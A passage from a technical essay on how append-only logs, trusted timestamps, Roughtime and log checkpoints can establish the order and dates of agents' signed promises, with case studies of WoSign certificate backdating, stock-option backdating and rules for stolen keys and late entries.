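|---|---|---|
| A signs the release and sends it to S | 10:10 | 10:00 |
| S signs the promise to B and sends it to B | 10:00 | 10:05 |
| The log records the release | 10:12 | 10:20 |
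| The log records the promise to B | 10:20 | 10:06 |

In the early-promise case, S promised B the machine ten minutes before A gave it up, but the log lists the release first, so S appears to have waited for the release. In the late-release case, A had already signed and sent a release when S promised B the machine, but the log lists the promise first, so S appears to have equivocated.

S can prevent the second misreading by waiting until the release is in the log. B can prevent the first by logging S's promise as soon as it arrives, since Birkholz and colleagues let clients register a statement on its issuer's behalf. If neither does this, a reader needs evidence other than the order of the log's entries.

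### What RFC 9943 says about order

The earlier warning that a log's order may not match the order of signing comes from Section 9.1 of RFC 9943. It applies unless the service's registration policy, the set of checks that an entry must pass, specifies that the two orders match.

It's not obvious what a policy could truthfully state on this point. The service can't determine how long before a statement arrived the issuer signed it. It can only reject entries that fail some test. For example, S could number its entries, and the log could reject number 12 until it had number 11. That would put S's promises in S's order, but A's release would carry A's numbering, so the two sequences wouldn't show whether the release came before or after a given promise.

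Birkholz and colleagues require the service to register its policy in the log and to apply the latest registered version, so a reader can later look up which rule applied when a statement was registered. They also let the service register statements in batches. Unless the policy addresses order within a batch, the statements may not appear in the order they arrived.

Even the order of recording can change if somebody steals the key that signs receipts, because RFC 9943 then allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. Suppose A's release was at position 310 and S's promise to B at position 340, and the service rolls back to position 300. If B resubmits its promise before A resubmits the release, the new log will list them in the wrong order. The old receipts show the original positions, but the thief could have forged receipts too. A timestamp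 from somebody other than the log operator would be better evidence.

### How a trusted timestamp works

A timestamp authority is a service that signs statements about when it saw a piece of data. The usual way to request one is RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out. If A wants a timestamp for its release, the procedure is:

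1. A computes a hash of the signed release.
2. A sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function. It can add a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
3. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for that function, and returns a signed token. The token contains the hash, the time in UTC, a serial number, the policy the authority follows and A's nonce. It can also contain an accuracy and an ordering field.
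4. A checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and checks that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate. It then keeps the token with the release.

The authority never sees the release, so A can timestamp a confidential deal. The nonce prevents an attacker from passing off an old response as new.

The token doesn't identify who requested it, and anyone who has the hash can get one, so it is no evidence of who wrote the release. A's signature provides that evidence. A should timestamp the signature along with the text, because a token for the text alone wouldn't show when A signed it.

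Timestamps also help when a key has expired or its owner has revoked it. Suppose S revokes its signing key on Thursday and then denies Monday's promise. If a token shows that S's signature existed on Monday, while the key was still valid, the later revocation does not invalidate the signature. Adams and colleagues recommend getting the token within minutes or hours of signing. They add that a policy may give signers time to report a stolen key, and that a signature may not be safe to rely on until that time has passed.

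If a thief gets the authority's key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, even those from before the theft, because the thief can backdate new ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that users get tokens from two authorities. If the authority retires a key that has not been stolen, the key's old tokens remain valid as long as the revocation notice gives the reason. If it gives no reason, readers must treat them all as invalid.

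### When two timestamps can be ordered

The accuracy field shows how far the authority's clock may have been from the true time. If a token has the time *t* and the accuracy *a*, the authority created it between *t* − *a* and *t* + *a*. Take two tokens, with times *t*₁ and *t*₂ and accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. The authority created the first no later than *t*₁ + *a*₁, and the second no earlier than *t*₂ − *a*₂. The first certainly came before the second if

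*t*₁ + *a*₁ < *t*₂ − *a*₂, or equivalently *t*₂ − *t*₁ > *a*₁ + *a*₂.

To show which token came first, the two times must differ by more than the two accuracies added together. Suppose A's release has a token from 11:49:58 and S's promise to B has one from 11:50:01, each accurate to 2 seconds. The times differ by 3 seconds, but the combined error is 4. The release's token could date from any moment between 11:49:56 and 11:50:00, and the promise's from any moment between 11:49:59 and 11:50:03. These periods overlap by a second, so either token could have come first. If the clocks were accurate to half a second each, the combined error would be 1 second and the release's token would clearly be earlier.

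The ordering field can resolve this. If an authority sets it to true, readers can sort all of that authority's tokens by time, whatever their accuracy. If both tokens come from such an authority, the one stamped 11:49:58 came before the one stamped 11:50:01. The guarantee doesn't cover tokens from other authorities, and it doesn't help with a fixed deadline. A token stamped 11:59:59 and accurate to 2 seconds can't show that A's deposit came before noon, because the actual time could be as late as 12:00:01.

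A program can't sort tokens by serial number, because RFC 3161 requires serial numbers to be unique but not to increase. It also can't treat a token's time as exact when the accuracy field is missing. The authority may state its accuracy in its policy, but if it doesn't, a reader has no basis for ordering tokens whose times are close together.

### Proving that an entry is not older than it looks

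Sorting the tokens gives the order in which the authority issued them, which may differ from the order in which the agents signed. S signs the early promise at 10:00 but could wait until 10:15 to get a token for it. A's release, signed at 10:10, could have a token from 10:11. Both tokens would be genuine and their order certain, but the release's token would come first even though S signed the promise before A signed the release.

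A timestamp proves only that data existed by a certain time, and the data may be much older. To show that A's release came before the promise to B, a reader needs the latest possible time for the release and the earliest possible time for the promise. A timestamp can provide only the first.

To prove that an entry was made after a certain time, its author has to include something that nobody could have known before then, such as a recent checkpoint of the log. If S's promise to B contains a hash of the log's 10:15 checkpoint, S must have signed the promise after the operator produced that checkpoint. S should hash the whole signed checkpoint, including its time, and not only the root. The root changes only when an entry is added, so S might have known the 10:15 root since 09:00.

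If the 10:15 checkpoint covers A's release, the promise to B contains a hash that depends on the release, so readers can tell without a clock that the release came first. S could also include the release's hash directly in the promise to B. This adds only one field, and an honest S has good reason to do it whenever it rents out a machine that somebody has just given up.

But S decides which checkpoint to include, and an old one proves very little. The log's registration policy could therefore refuse any entry whose checkpoint is more than, say, ten minutes old. If the log recorded an entry at time *L*, its author must have signed it between *L* − 10 minutes and *L*. Two entries recorded at least ten minutes apart must have been signed in the order the log recorded them.

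This rule would have blocked the early promise. S signed it at 10:00, so it couldn't contain a later checkpoint, and by 10:20 the log would refuse it. S could sign a fresh copy for the log, but B would still have the original. If B had timestamped the original on arrival, B could prove that S made the promise before A's release. One drawback of the rule is that agents with poor connections have to sign again whenever an entry takes longer than ten minutes to arrive. Another is that it covers only signed entries, so S could still have made B the promise in an unsigned message at 09:30.

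### Linked timestamps and merge delays

The reliability of the ordering field in RFC 3161 depends entirely on the authority's honesty. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had already proposed a way to reduce this dependence in 1991. In their scheme, the timestamping service numbers its requests and puts details of the previous request, with a hash of the links before it, into each new certificate. It also tells each customer who made the next request. Anyone who doubts certificate 57 can ask the holder of certificate 58, which contains details of request 57. To insert another certificate between them later, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold.

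A group of customers could still help the service prepare a false chain, but publication makes this harder. Surety, which sold linked timestamps, printed a hash of its records in a newspaper each week, so a forger would have had to change every printed copy. Adams and colleagues list eight timestamping patents that they knew of, four of them by Haber and Stornetta, but their own protocol doesn't require links.

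An append-only log links its entries much as Haber and Stornetta's scheme links its certificates, so it offers the same assurance about the order of recording. Like other timestamps, the certificates don't show when a document was written, since a customer can submit an old one.

Certificate Transparency, by contrast, lets a log respond to a submission before doing the slower work of adding the entry. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log can immediately return a signed certificate timestamp, which gives the time and commits the log to including the certificate within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours.

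With a delay like this, B could search the log at 11:00 on Wednesday and miss a promise from S to A that had received a signed timestamp at 10:00. B couldn't rule out a conflicting promise until the delay had passed, which for a Friday booking would use up half the time left. Entries may also join the log out of timestamp order, so the promise to B could have an earlier timestamp than the release but a later position in the log. Readers would need a rule for whether timestamp or position determines which came first.

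RFC 9943 avoids both problems by requiring the service to register a statement before it releases the receipt. Some newer Certificate Transparency logs also put the entry's position in the signed timestamp, so they must assign the position first. A commitment log should do the same. A may have to wait a few seconds longer for its receipt, but the receipt will then show the entry's position, not just that the entry will be added.

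Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, shows why it can be useful to get the order and the time from different services. Its signing certificates last about ten minutes, so anyone who checks a signature later needs evidence that the signer made it within that period. Sigstore's log, Rekor, used to supply the time from its own clock, so users had to trust its operator. With version 2 of Rekor, released in October 2025, signers instead get an RFC 3161 token from a timestamp authority, and Sigstore runs a public one. A commitment log could do the same, and its operator would then need the authority's help to misstate when S made a promise.

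### Roughtime

Time servers can also be wrong, and most protocols give users no way to prove it. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental protocol that gives them one. A client sends a server a nonce, and the server returns a signed response with a time and a radius, which is the server's estimate of its error in seconds. The response depends on the nonce, so the server must have produced it after the client chose the nonce.

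The client then queries a second server, using a nonce that it computes from the first response and a new random number. The second response must therefore be later than the first. Each further query links to the previous response in the same way. The client uses at least three servers and queries them all twice in the same order.

If the client received response *i* before response *j*, the earliest time *i* allows must not be later than the latest time *j* allows. In symbols, *t*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ ≤ *t*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ, where *t* is the time and *r* the radius. Suppose the first server answers 11:50:10 with a radius of 2 seconds, and the second then answers 11:50:03 with a radius of 3. The first response puts the time at 11:50:08 or later, but the second puts it at 11:50:06 or earlier. Anyone can verify from the linked responses that at least one server is wrong, but not which one.

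The second round catches errors that the first can miss. If the first server's clock is slow, the later responses from other servers will look normal. In the second round, the slow server answers after them, and its earlier timestamp contradicts theirs.

Roughtime is meant to help devices set their clocks, but S could adapt it to show the earliest and latest times it could have signed a promise. S first gets a response with the time 10:15:00 and a radius of 3 seconds, and includes its hash in the promise to B. After signing, S makes a second query with a nonce computed from the signed promise and a random number. If the second response has the time 10:15:20 and a radius of 3 seconds, S must have signed between 10:14:57 and 10:15:23. S would need to keep the requests, responses and random numbers for others to check this.

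These limits are reliable only if the servers' clocks are accurate and their keys are secure. Ladd and Dansarie state that a valid response doesn't prove its time is correct, and warn that someone who steals one of a server's temporary keys can sign false times within that key's validity period, even after the key has expired. The main protection is to use several servers run by different organisations.

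The protocol is close to publication as an Experimental RFC. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved it on 27 March 2026, according to IANA (2026), which maintains the internet's protocol registries. The IESG noted that several implementations exist. On 10 September, the IETF's *Roughtime* (2026) page still showed draft 19. The draft does not specify who should maintain the list of trusted servers or who should judge reports of false times, although Ladd and Dansarie call both essential for security. Anyone using Roughtime for a commitment log today would have to arrange both.

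### The Agent Record draft

Among the proposals for agents' logs, *The Agent Record*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, comes closest to combining these methods. It describes append-only logs of an agent's identity, history and stored memory. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on 13 February 2027. According to the draft, a registry at 1f916.ai already runs the design for more than 600 agents. That figure is the project's own, and the draft states that nobody has yet built an independent verifier from its text.

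Each event in a log contains the hash of the event before it. In the project's deployment, the registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes. The registry should also give the agent a signed receipt when it accepts an event. If the event never appears under a later checkpoint, the agent can publish the receipt as proof that the registry left it out. The draft doesn't set a maximum delay, so the agent has to judge when to complain.

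Witnesses fetch each checkpoint, confirm that it extends the last one they saw, and publish a countersignature where the registry can't change it. A witness that sees a log for the first time has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with, so its countersignature shows only that the registry signed the checkpoint. The registry could have rewritten the log just before signing.

Anyone who checks an agent's exported record gets one of four verdicts:

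| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof is valid, and a witness whose key the reader already had confirms that the log extends an earlier version |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | Every proof is valid under a registry key that the reader got separately, but there is no such confirmation from a witness |
| Unanchored | Every proof is valid, but all the keys came with the record |
| Diverged | A proof failed, a key didn't match the one the reader had, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witness had seen a different version |

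The unanchored verdict covers a simple fraud. S could invent a history, sign it with newly generated keys and send B those keys along with the record, and all the signatures would be valid. Two outside reviewers found that the project's own verifier was open to versions of this fraud because it checked some signatures against keys from the record under test. A later internal review found another version, as well as a flaw that made the verifier accept forged proofs for logs with more than 2³² (about 4.3 billion) entries.

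None of the four verdicts is a finding about promises, since even a witnessed record can contain both of S's promises for Friday.

The draft's claims about time are stronger than its design supports. It states that witnessed checkpoints fix the time of each event to within one interval, but a witness signs only the log's name, size and root, not a time. The witness's record must include the checkpoint's creation time, but that time comes from the registry, and the draft doesn't tell witnesses to compare it with their own clocks. The countersignatures therefore establish the order of checkpoints, but readers still depend on the registry for the time unless they can date the witness's publication in some other way. Other transparency logs use a countersignature format in which the witness also signs its own time, and the draft could easily adopt it.

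It also claims that readers can always tell whether an agent made a signature before or after revoking its key. This is true if the log recorded the signature before the revocation. If the signature first appears in the log after the revocation, the agent could have made it before or after revoking the key, as with any late entry.

The draft handles corrections well. An agent can log an attestation, which is a signed claim about another agent, and later log a retraction. The retraction refers to the original but must not alter it, so readers can see which claims stood at any given time. The issue date is always the time of registration. An author who wants to mention an earlier date puts it in the text of the claim, which keeps claimed time separate from log time. When an agent disputes or retracts an attestation, its signature must also cover that attestation's identifier. In an earlier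 version it didn't, so the registry could present a dispute as signed even though the signature didn't cover which attestation was disputed.

A retraction of a promise would also have to meet the earlier rules on revocation, because S can't withdraw a promise as freely as an opinion.

### When the promises are in different logs

The Agent Record draft gives each agent its own log. A's release could then be in A's log while S's promise to B is in S's log, even if the same registry runs both. Positions in separate logs don't show which entry came first, so readers have to compare times.

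Suppose both logs publish checkpoints every five minutes, A's log at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10, and S's log at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:12. The release first appears in the 10:10 checkpoint. A's log must have recorded it after 10:05 and no later than 10:10. The finding depends on where the promise to B first appears:

| First checkpoint with the promise to B | When S's log recorded it | Order |
|---|---|---|
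| 10:02 | 09:57 to 10:02 | Promise first |
| 10:07 | 10:02 to 10:07 | Open |
| 10:12 | 10:07 to 10:12 | Open |
| 10:17 | 10:12 to 10:17 | Release first |

In general, the order is certain if the two checkpoints are at least one interval (five minutes) apart. If the logs' clocks can be wrong by *e*₁ and *e*₂, the checkpoints must be at least five minutes plus *e*₁ + *e*₂ apart. This is the RFC 3161 rule with the checkpoint interval added.

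With accurate clocks, readers can always order two entries that the logs recorded ten minutes apart. If both logs publish their checkpoints at the same moments, five minutes is enough. Staggered checkpoints require a longer gap. In the example, S's log publishes two minutes after A's, so readers need a gap of seven minutes to be sure of the order if the release came first, and eight minutes if the promise did. If the release came only two minutes before the promise, the order would always be uncertain with these staggered checkpoints, but it would be uncertain only 60% of the time if the logs published together. Operators can get this improvement just by agreeing on a timetable.

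The logs may also record a time for each entry, which would narrow these periods to a few seconds. A reader then has to trust each operator to date its entries honestly, but can check those times against the checkpoints.

Cross-logging is one way to avoid comparing clocks. RFC 9943 lets issuers register the same signed statement with several services, so A could also put its release into S's log. Suppose A's log records the release at 10:06 and S's log records the promise at 10:09. If each log then receives a copy of the other's entry at 10:12, the copies will make the logs disagree, because A's log will show the release first and S's log will show the promise first. To avoid this, S should wait to promise the machine to B until the release is in the log that will record the promise.

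The logs can also record each other's checkpoints. If S's log enters the 10:10 checkpoint from A's log at 10:11, everything that checkpoint covers came before everything S's log records afterwards. A promise to B at 10:11:30 would then clearly be later than the release, although the table above does not settle the order in that case. This method takes one entry per checkpoint, however many promises the logs hold, and reveals nothing about the promises, but the operators must cooperate.

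A shared timestamp authority requires less cooperation. Each agent gets a token for every entry before submitting it, and if the authority guarantees ordering, readers can sort entries from any number of logs. The authority sees only hashes. But all the logs depend on one key. A second authority is a safeguard, but if the first one's key is stolen, the combined error returns unless the second also guarantees ordering and has issued a token for every entry. An agent can still wait before asking for a token, so the promise should include a recent checkpoint here too. The authority also can't help B find promises in logs that B doesn't know about.

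A single log settles the order of recording by position and gives B one place to search. It also gives one operator the power to delay or refuse entries, and competing platforms may be unwilling to send their customers' promises to a rival's log. But only promises that could conflict have to be in the same log. S could name one log for each machine, and B could refuse any booking of machine M1 that isn't in M1's log. A's release would have to go in M1's log too, whatever log A uses for its other business.

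## Backdated promises and backdated revocations

A log fixes the order of its entries, but the author of an entry can write any date in the text. On Thursday, S could log a revocation of A's booking and date the revocation Tuesday. If S had been offline since Tuesday, the date may be true. But S may also have invented it after promising the machine to B on Wednesday, and the entry would look the same.

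### What a false date could gain

The gain depends on the kind of entry:

| Trick | What S hopes readers will believe | What the log shows | What the log cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Wednesday, S logs a promise to B dated the previous Saturday | B booked before A, who booked on Monday | It recorded A's promise two days before B's | Whether S promised B anything outside the log on Saturday |
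| S promises B the machine on Wednesday, and on Thursday logs a revocation of A's booking dated Tuesday | The two promises never overlapped | It held both promises, and no revocation, from Wednesday to Thursday | Whether S told A privately on Tuesday |
| On Wednesday, S reports that a thief took its key on Sunday | The thief signed Monday's promise to A | S's key signed the promise, and nobody had yet reported a theft | Who was using the key on Monday |
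| On Monday, S logs the hashes of two hidden texts, one revoking A's booking and one confirming it, and later opens the one it prefers | S had made up its mind on Monday | The opened text matches a hash from Monday | What the other text says |

S doesn't have to falsify any dates, because it really has written both hidden texts by Monday. It decides afterwards which of them readers will see. With enough sealed entries, S can prepare for almost anything. Eight entries, for example, would cover every combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions. Readers can count the entries S never unsealed, but they can't read them.

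The Agent Record draft on the IETF's site uses seals to protect agents' stored memories. It states that a seal proves only that the content hasn't changed since the agent sealed it, not that it was true. A commitment log should also give a sealed entry no effect until its author opens it. A revocation that S sealed on Monday and opened on Friday would then count from Friday.

Seals are still useful when two parties must decide at the same time, as with the priced exits described earlier. Each party should get one seal and a deadline for opening it, and an unopened seal should count under the contract as a decision to stay.

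### The WoSign certificates

Web certificates are a well-documented case of false dates. The hash function SHA-1 had become too weak to protect signatures, so the industry banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's "notBefore" date, when its validity starts. But the issuer chooses that date, and Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains that nothing in the cryptography ties it to the time of signing. An issuer could therefore sell a working SHA-1 certificate in 2016 by dating it 2015.

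Some customers badly wanted one, such as payment companies whose old terminals couldn't use the replacement. The open way to help them was to ask browser makers for an exception, as happened in February 2016 for eight certificates for the payment processor Worldpay. Backdating avoided the public request, the browsers' block and a bad audit report.

Mozilla suspected that WoSign, a Chinese issuer, had backdated 62 certificates. All were dated 20 December 2015 in Chinese time, a Sunday. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* counts 939 certificates from the same template, nearly all dated on working days. Their times fell within working hours, with a gap for lunch, so staff had probably approved them by hand. The times on the 62 were spread over all 24 hours, as they would be if software had changed the date but not the time of day.

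Six of the 62 also contained signed timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. An issuer must obtain such a timestamp before signing the certificate that contains it. One certificate dated 20 December contained a timestamp from 18 January, so WoSign can't have signed it before then, assuming the log's clock was right. The two dates were 10 to 28 days apart in the six certificates, but at most 51 hours apart in the rest of the 898 certificates of this type that WoSign had issued with embedded timestamps.

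Three of the six timestamps came from 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed. WoSign had backdated those certificates too, but they would have worked without backdating. The cryptographic proof that WoSign got around the ban therefore covers only three certificates, and the evidence that it did so with most of the others is circumstantial.

Some of the circumstantial evidence is strong. In July 2016, a researcher changed one parameter in a request to StartCom, an Israeli certificate issuer that WoSign had bought without disclosing it, and received two new SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015. StartCom had also supplied a SHA-1 certificate with that date to Tyro, an Australian payment company. That certificate first appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's old one expired. StartCom's website had been down for an upgrade on 20 December 2015.

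According to Mozilla, WoSign conceded that eight certificates were backdated. It blamed delays and a software bug for the six with timestamps, admitted that the researcher's two were improper, and maintained that it had issued the rest in 2015. But the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, reported that WoSign had admitted to backdating 64. WoSign examined 64 certificates in its report but, by Mozilla's breakdown, described 47 as normal orders, so the group may have mistaken the number examined for the number admitted.

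Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) set out the penalty on 24 October. Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016 but continue to accept older ones, to avoid disrupting existing websites. Mozilla also blocked the certificates it had identified as backdated and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong. A later entry in Mozilla's bug tracker records that WoSign lost its WebTrust seal, which issuers earn by passing an audit.

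The cutoff relied on the date that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla knew this, and warned that if anyone found further backdating, it would permanently stop trusting all the companies' existing roots, the master certificates on which their other certificates depend. This threat works on a company whose whole business depends on those roots, but it would do little to deter an agent whose owner can start again under a new name.

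### Why browsers now use log timestamps

A browser can partly distrust a certificate issuer by accepting its old certificates and rejecting its new ones. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) describes how Chrome now does this with a setting called SCTNotAfter. Chrome accepts a certificate from that issuer only if at least one of the certificate's log timestamps is earlier than a chosen cutoff. The issuer can still write a false date on a new certificate, but it also needs an old timestamp from a log, and an honestly run log won't supply one.

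Mozilla couldn't have relied on this in 2016, because many certificates weren't in any log. Browsers have since made logging a condition of trust, so nearly every certificate they accept comes with a date that its issuer didn't choose.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) applied the method to two issuers, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Chrome stopped trusting by default any of their certificates whose earliest log timestamp was later than 31 July 2025. Another issuer, Firmaprofesional (2026), reports that Chrome set a cutoff of 30 September 2026 for one of its roots.

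The cutoff can also lie in the past. If a thief steals an issuer's key in March and the issuer discovers the theft in May, Chrome can set the cutoff just before the theft. Certificates with earlier timestamps continue to work, and the thief can't get a new one accepted by dating it February. A commitment log would protect S in the same way. Somebody who steals S's key on Sunday can sign a promise dated Saturday, but can't give it a Saturday timestamp in the log.

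Firefox uses log timestamps to estimate a certificate's age, because its CRLite filter of revoked certificates can give a wrong answer about a certificate newer than the filter. In *pass the embedded SCT list extension (if present) to TrustDomain::CheckRevocation*, the developer keeler replaced the issuer's date with the earliest embedded timestamp because issuers can backdate certificates. A reviewer with experience of Chrome's policy warned that such checks require more trust in the logs. An attacker had once compromised the key of a DigiCert log, and anyone who holds such a key can sign timestamps with any date. keeler answered that the change was meant to prevent false alarms, not to defend against malicious issuers.

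A log operator could also collude with an issuer to backdate an entry. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) checks for this by comparing the timestamps of neighbouring entries. If a log adds an entry today with a timestamp from last week, the entry is out of order by more than the maximum merge delay, and the log's signed checkpoint proves it. The check misses smaller discrepancies because a delay within the limit is legitimate. In a commitment log that assigns each entry its position before issuing a receipt, almost any false log timestamp would look out of order.

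### How much prompt reporting helps

Log timestamps can't stop an author from waiting to see what happens before it submits an entry. American executives once had months to do this when reporting their stock options, and a change in the reporting rules gives some idea of what the delay was worth.

A stock option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. Suppose a share costs $100 today and cost $80 three weeks ago. If the company grants an executive an option today but dates it three weeks back, the executive can buy at $80 and starts $20 ahead on each share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in 2003 that the software company Peregrine Systems had done this systematically. According to the SEC, between quarterly board meetings an administrator looked back for the day with the lowest share price and declared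 it the grant date.

If companies backdate grants to days when the share price was low, the price will tend to fall before the official grant date and rise after it. Earlier research had found this pattern, but it had other possible explanations. Executives might foresee a rise and arrange a grant just before it, or hold back good news until after the grant.

*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) used the rule change to separate these explanations. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant, which could mean a delay of more than thirteen months for a grant in early January. Under the new rule, they had to report within two business days. They could still time grants and news, but they had far fewer past dates to choose from.

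The researchers collected 3,735 option grants made to chief executives from 29 August 2002 to 30 November 2004. They left out grants on a predictable annual date, which are hard to backdate, and grants whose price didn't match the market price. Abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that the wider market doesn't explain, averaged about −1% in the month before a grant and 2% in the month after.

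They compared this period with January 2000 to August 2002, using only companies covered by the same database in both periods. The average abnormal return under the old rule was about six times as large as under the new one in the week before a grant, and about five times as large in the week after, so the pattern shrank by roughly 80%.

What remained depended on when the executive filed:

| Time from grant to report | Abnormal returns around the grant |
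|---|---|
| Up to one day | None |
| Two days | Negative on the day of the grant, positive the day after |
| Longer than the rule allowed | The same pattern, but stronger |

About a fifth of the reports were late. Heron and Lie conclude that backdating explains most of the earlier pattern and that some companies continued it under the new rule. They acknowledge that closer investor scrutiny of executives after Enron and WorldCom collapsed may also have discouraged backdating. But closer scrutiny of everyone wouldn't explain why late filers differed from prompt ones.

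Companies weren't assigned their filing dates at random, though. Those that report within a day may be more honest, so the table doesn't prove that faster filing would have made the others more honest. The study also doesn't measure how often backdating happened, only how much it paid. An administrator with two days to look back may cheat as often as before but gain much less.

The fifth of reports that were filed late show why a commitment log shouldn't rely on a deadline alone. The SEC's rule required executives to report quickly, but those who broke it could still pick a favourable date. A log should remove that benefit by not allowing a late entry to take effect from the earlier date.

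### Stolen keys and the invalidity date

Key theft is harder to handle because the victim usually has to report it late. Suppose a thief copies S's key on Sunday and uses it on Monday to promise the machine to B. S finds out on Wednesday and revokes the key. If readers doubted only the signatures made after Wednesday, S would be held to the thief's promise.

RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates and revocation lists, allows for this with two dates. The revocation date is when the issuer processed the revocation. The optional invalidity date is the known or suspected date on which the thief got the key or the certificate became invalid for another reason. The invalidity date may be earlier than revocation lists the issuer has already published, but the revocation date should not be. In the example, the revocation date is Wednesday and the invalidity date is Sunday, so readers know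 to re-examine Monday's promise.

S could abuse this by signing the promise to A itself on Monday and then, after receiving a better offer on Wednesday, reporting that a thief had taken its key on Sunday. The Agent Record draft on the IETF's site states that an attacker's signatures look exactly like the agent's own until the agent revokes the key, and that this period can be shortened but not eliminated. It recommends signing the revocation with the old key, and having the log label a revocation as weaker if it rests only on the agent's registry login. The old key's signature still wouldn't establish the date of the theft, since S has that key whether or not a thief has it too.

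If S claims a theft, the entries since Sunday should therefore be marked as disputed but stay in force, because under the earlier rule S can't cancel a promise alone by blaming a thief. Readers can then look at what S did. If S accepted A's deposit on Tuesday and asked when A would arrive, it evidently knew about Monday's promise. S should also have to list every entry since Sunday that it disowns. If it disowns its one unprofitable promise and stands by nine profitable ones, it should have to explain why.

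An honest victim can search the log for entries in its own name, which the owner of a stolen web key often has no way to do. If S checked daily, it would find the thief's promise to B within a day. The rules could therefore limit how far back a theft report may reach. With a limit of 24 hours, S could dispute an entry only within a day of its log time, and B would know that a later theft report could not undo the promise. A victim that was offline for longer could miss its chance to dispute a thief's entry.

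If S owes A the same compensation whether it breaks the promise or blames a thief, it gains nothing by inventing a thief. But the same rule makes a real victim of theft pay for promises it never made. For valuable bookings, the parties could require a second signature from a key that S stores elsewhere, so that stealing one key isn't enough to forge a promise.

### Honest records made late

Many backdated entries are accurate. Suppose A phones S on Tuesday to release it from a promise, and on Thursday they sign and log a statement that A did so. The statement is accurate because the call took place, and it would be a fabrication if nobody had phoned.

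Writing for business lawyers in *Backdating*, Kwall and Duhl (2008) distinguish backdating that memorialises an event from backdating that fabricates one. They argue that whether backdating is proper depends on its purpose and effect. They also warn that the line between memorialising and fabricating is often unclear, and that even a clear line doesn't always separate proper backdating from improper.

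Board minutes are a routine case of backdating. A secretary may write them up weeks after a meeting, and the National Law Review advises that, under New York law, they should carry the date of the meeting. It also accepts backdating a confidentiality agreement to the day two companies agreed on it, if they signed it later.

Technical systems have harmless false dates too. A participant in the forum thread *Possible race condition observed with autocert* mentions that Let's Encrypt dates its certificates an hour early. Browsers on computers with slow clocks might otherwise reject a new certificate as not yet valid. Mozilla's policy allowed small adjustments for technical compatibility but not backdating to avoid a deadline.

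Delay can raise suspicion even when nobody writes a false date. Stoel Rives' *Corporate Law Alert* describes boards that approve option grants by written consent, with some directors' signatures arriving after the intended grant date. If the share price rises in the meantime, the grant can look backdated even though nobody meant to choose a lower price. A release that needs two signatures could raise the same doubt. If A's agent signs on Tuesday and its manager signs on Thursday, the release should count from Thursday, when the log has both signatures.

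An accurate record can still harm somebody who relied on the log. Suppose A released S by phone on Tuesday, but nobody logged it. On Wednesday another customer, D, finds A's booking in the log and pays A to take it over. On Thursday A and S truthfully log the phone call. If the release counted against D from Tuesday, D would have paid for a booking that had already ended and could not have found this out by checking.

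### A rule with two dates

The log should keep both the log time and the claimed time of each entry. The log time determines when the entry takes effect against third parties. The claimed time is the author's account, and it can count against the author or between parties who have both signed it.

Let *L* be an entry's log time and *c* its claimed time, and suppose D reads the log at time *r* and acts on what it finds. If claimed time counted against D, S and A could add an entry after *r* with a *c* before *r*, and so change D's position too late for D to respond. If only log time counts, an entry affects D's decision only when *L* ≤ *r*, so *c* makes no difference to D, whether it is true or false.

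Proof that *c* is true wouldn't change this. If A had signed a written release on Tuesday and obtained a trusted timestamp for it, the timestamp would be good evidence that S was free on Wednesday, and could clear S of equivocation for promising the machine to B. But D couldn't have seen a timestamp that A hadn't shared, so D still shouldn't lose its booking because of the release.

A and S can use the claimed date to settle matters between themselves, such as when a refund became due. Other readers should be more careful with it, because A might sign a false Tuesday date as a favour to S. Without independent evidence, they should conclude that they can't establish whether the release or the promise to B came first.

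The claimed time can also hurt the agent that wrote it. If S logs a promise to B on Wednesday and dates it the previous Saturday, B still doesn't come ahead of A, because A's promise has the earlier log time. And if S did promise B the machine on Saturday, it already owed B those hours when it promised them to A on Monday. S has then admitted to equivocating on Monday, two days earlier than the log showed.

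A similar idea came out of the WoSign affair. Markham (2016), who led Mozilla's investigation, proposed in *Ballot proposal for Issuance Date* that issuers could continue to backdate certificates if they did so transparently, but that concealed backdating should break the rules. He didn't want a complete ban because some older software needed backdating. A certificate's permitted lifetime would still run from the date written in it, so choosing an earlier date would make it expire sooner.

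### An agent that revoked while offline

The rule is hardest on an honest agent that can't reach the log. Suppose S may revoke its promise at any time before A pays, without notice. S loses its connection just after 08:00 on Tuesday and signs a revocation at 09:00. The log records A's deposit at 10:30. S reconnects at 13:00, and the log then records the revocation with a claimed time of 09:00.

Now suppose instead that S was online all morning, received a better offer at noon, and at 13:00 wrote a revocation with the same false date. A might prefer a compromise in which entries count from their claimed time if they reach the log within a fixed grace period. The table compares the possible rules:

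| Rule | S really revoked at 09:00 | S invented the date at 13:00 | When A can be sure of its booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed time | S is free | S is free | Never, while S can add entries |
| Six-hour grace period | S is free | S is free | 16:30 |
| Two-hour grace period | S is bound | S is bound | 12:30 |
| Log time | S is bound | S is bound | 10:30 |

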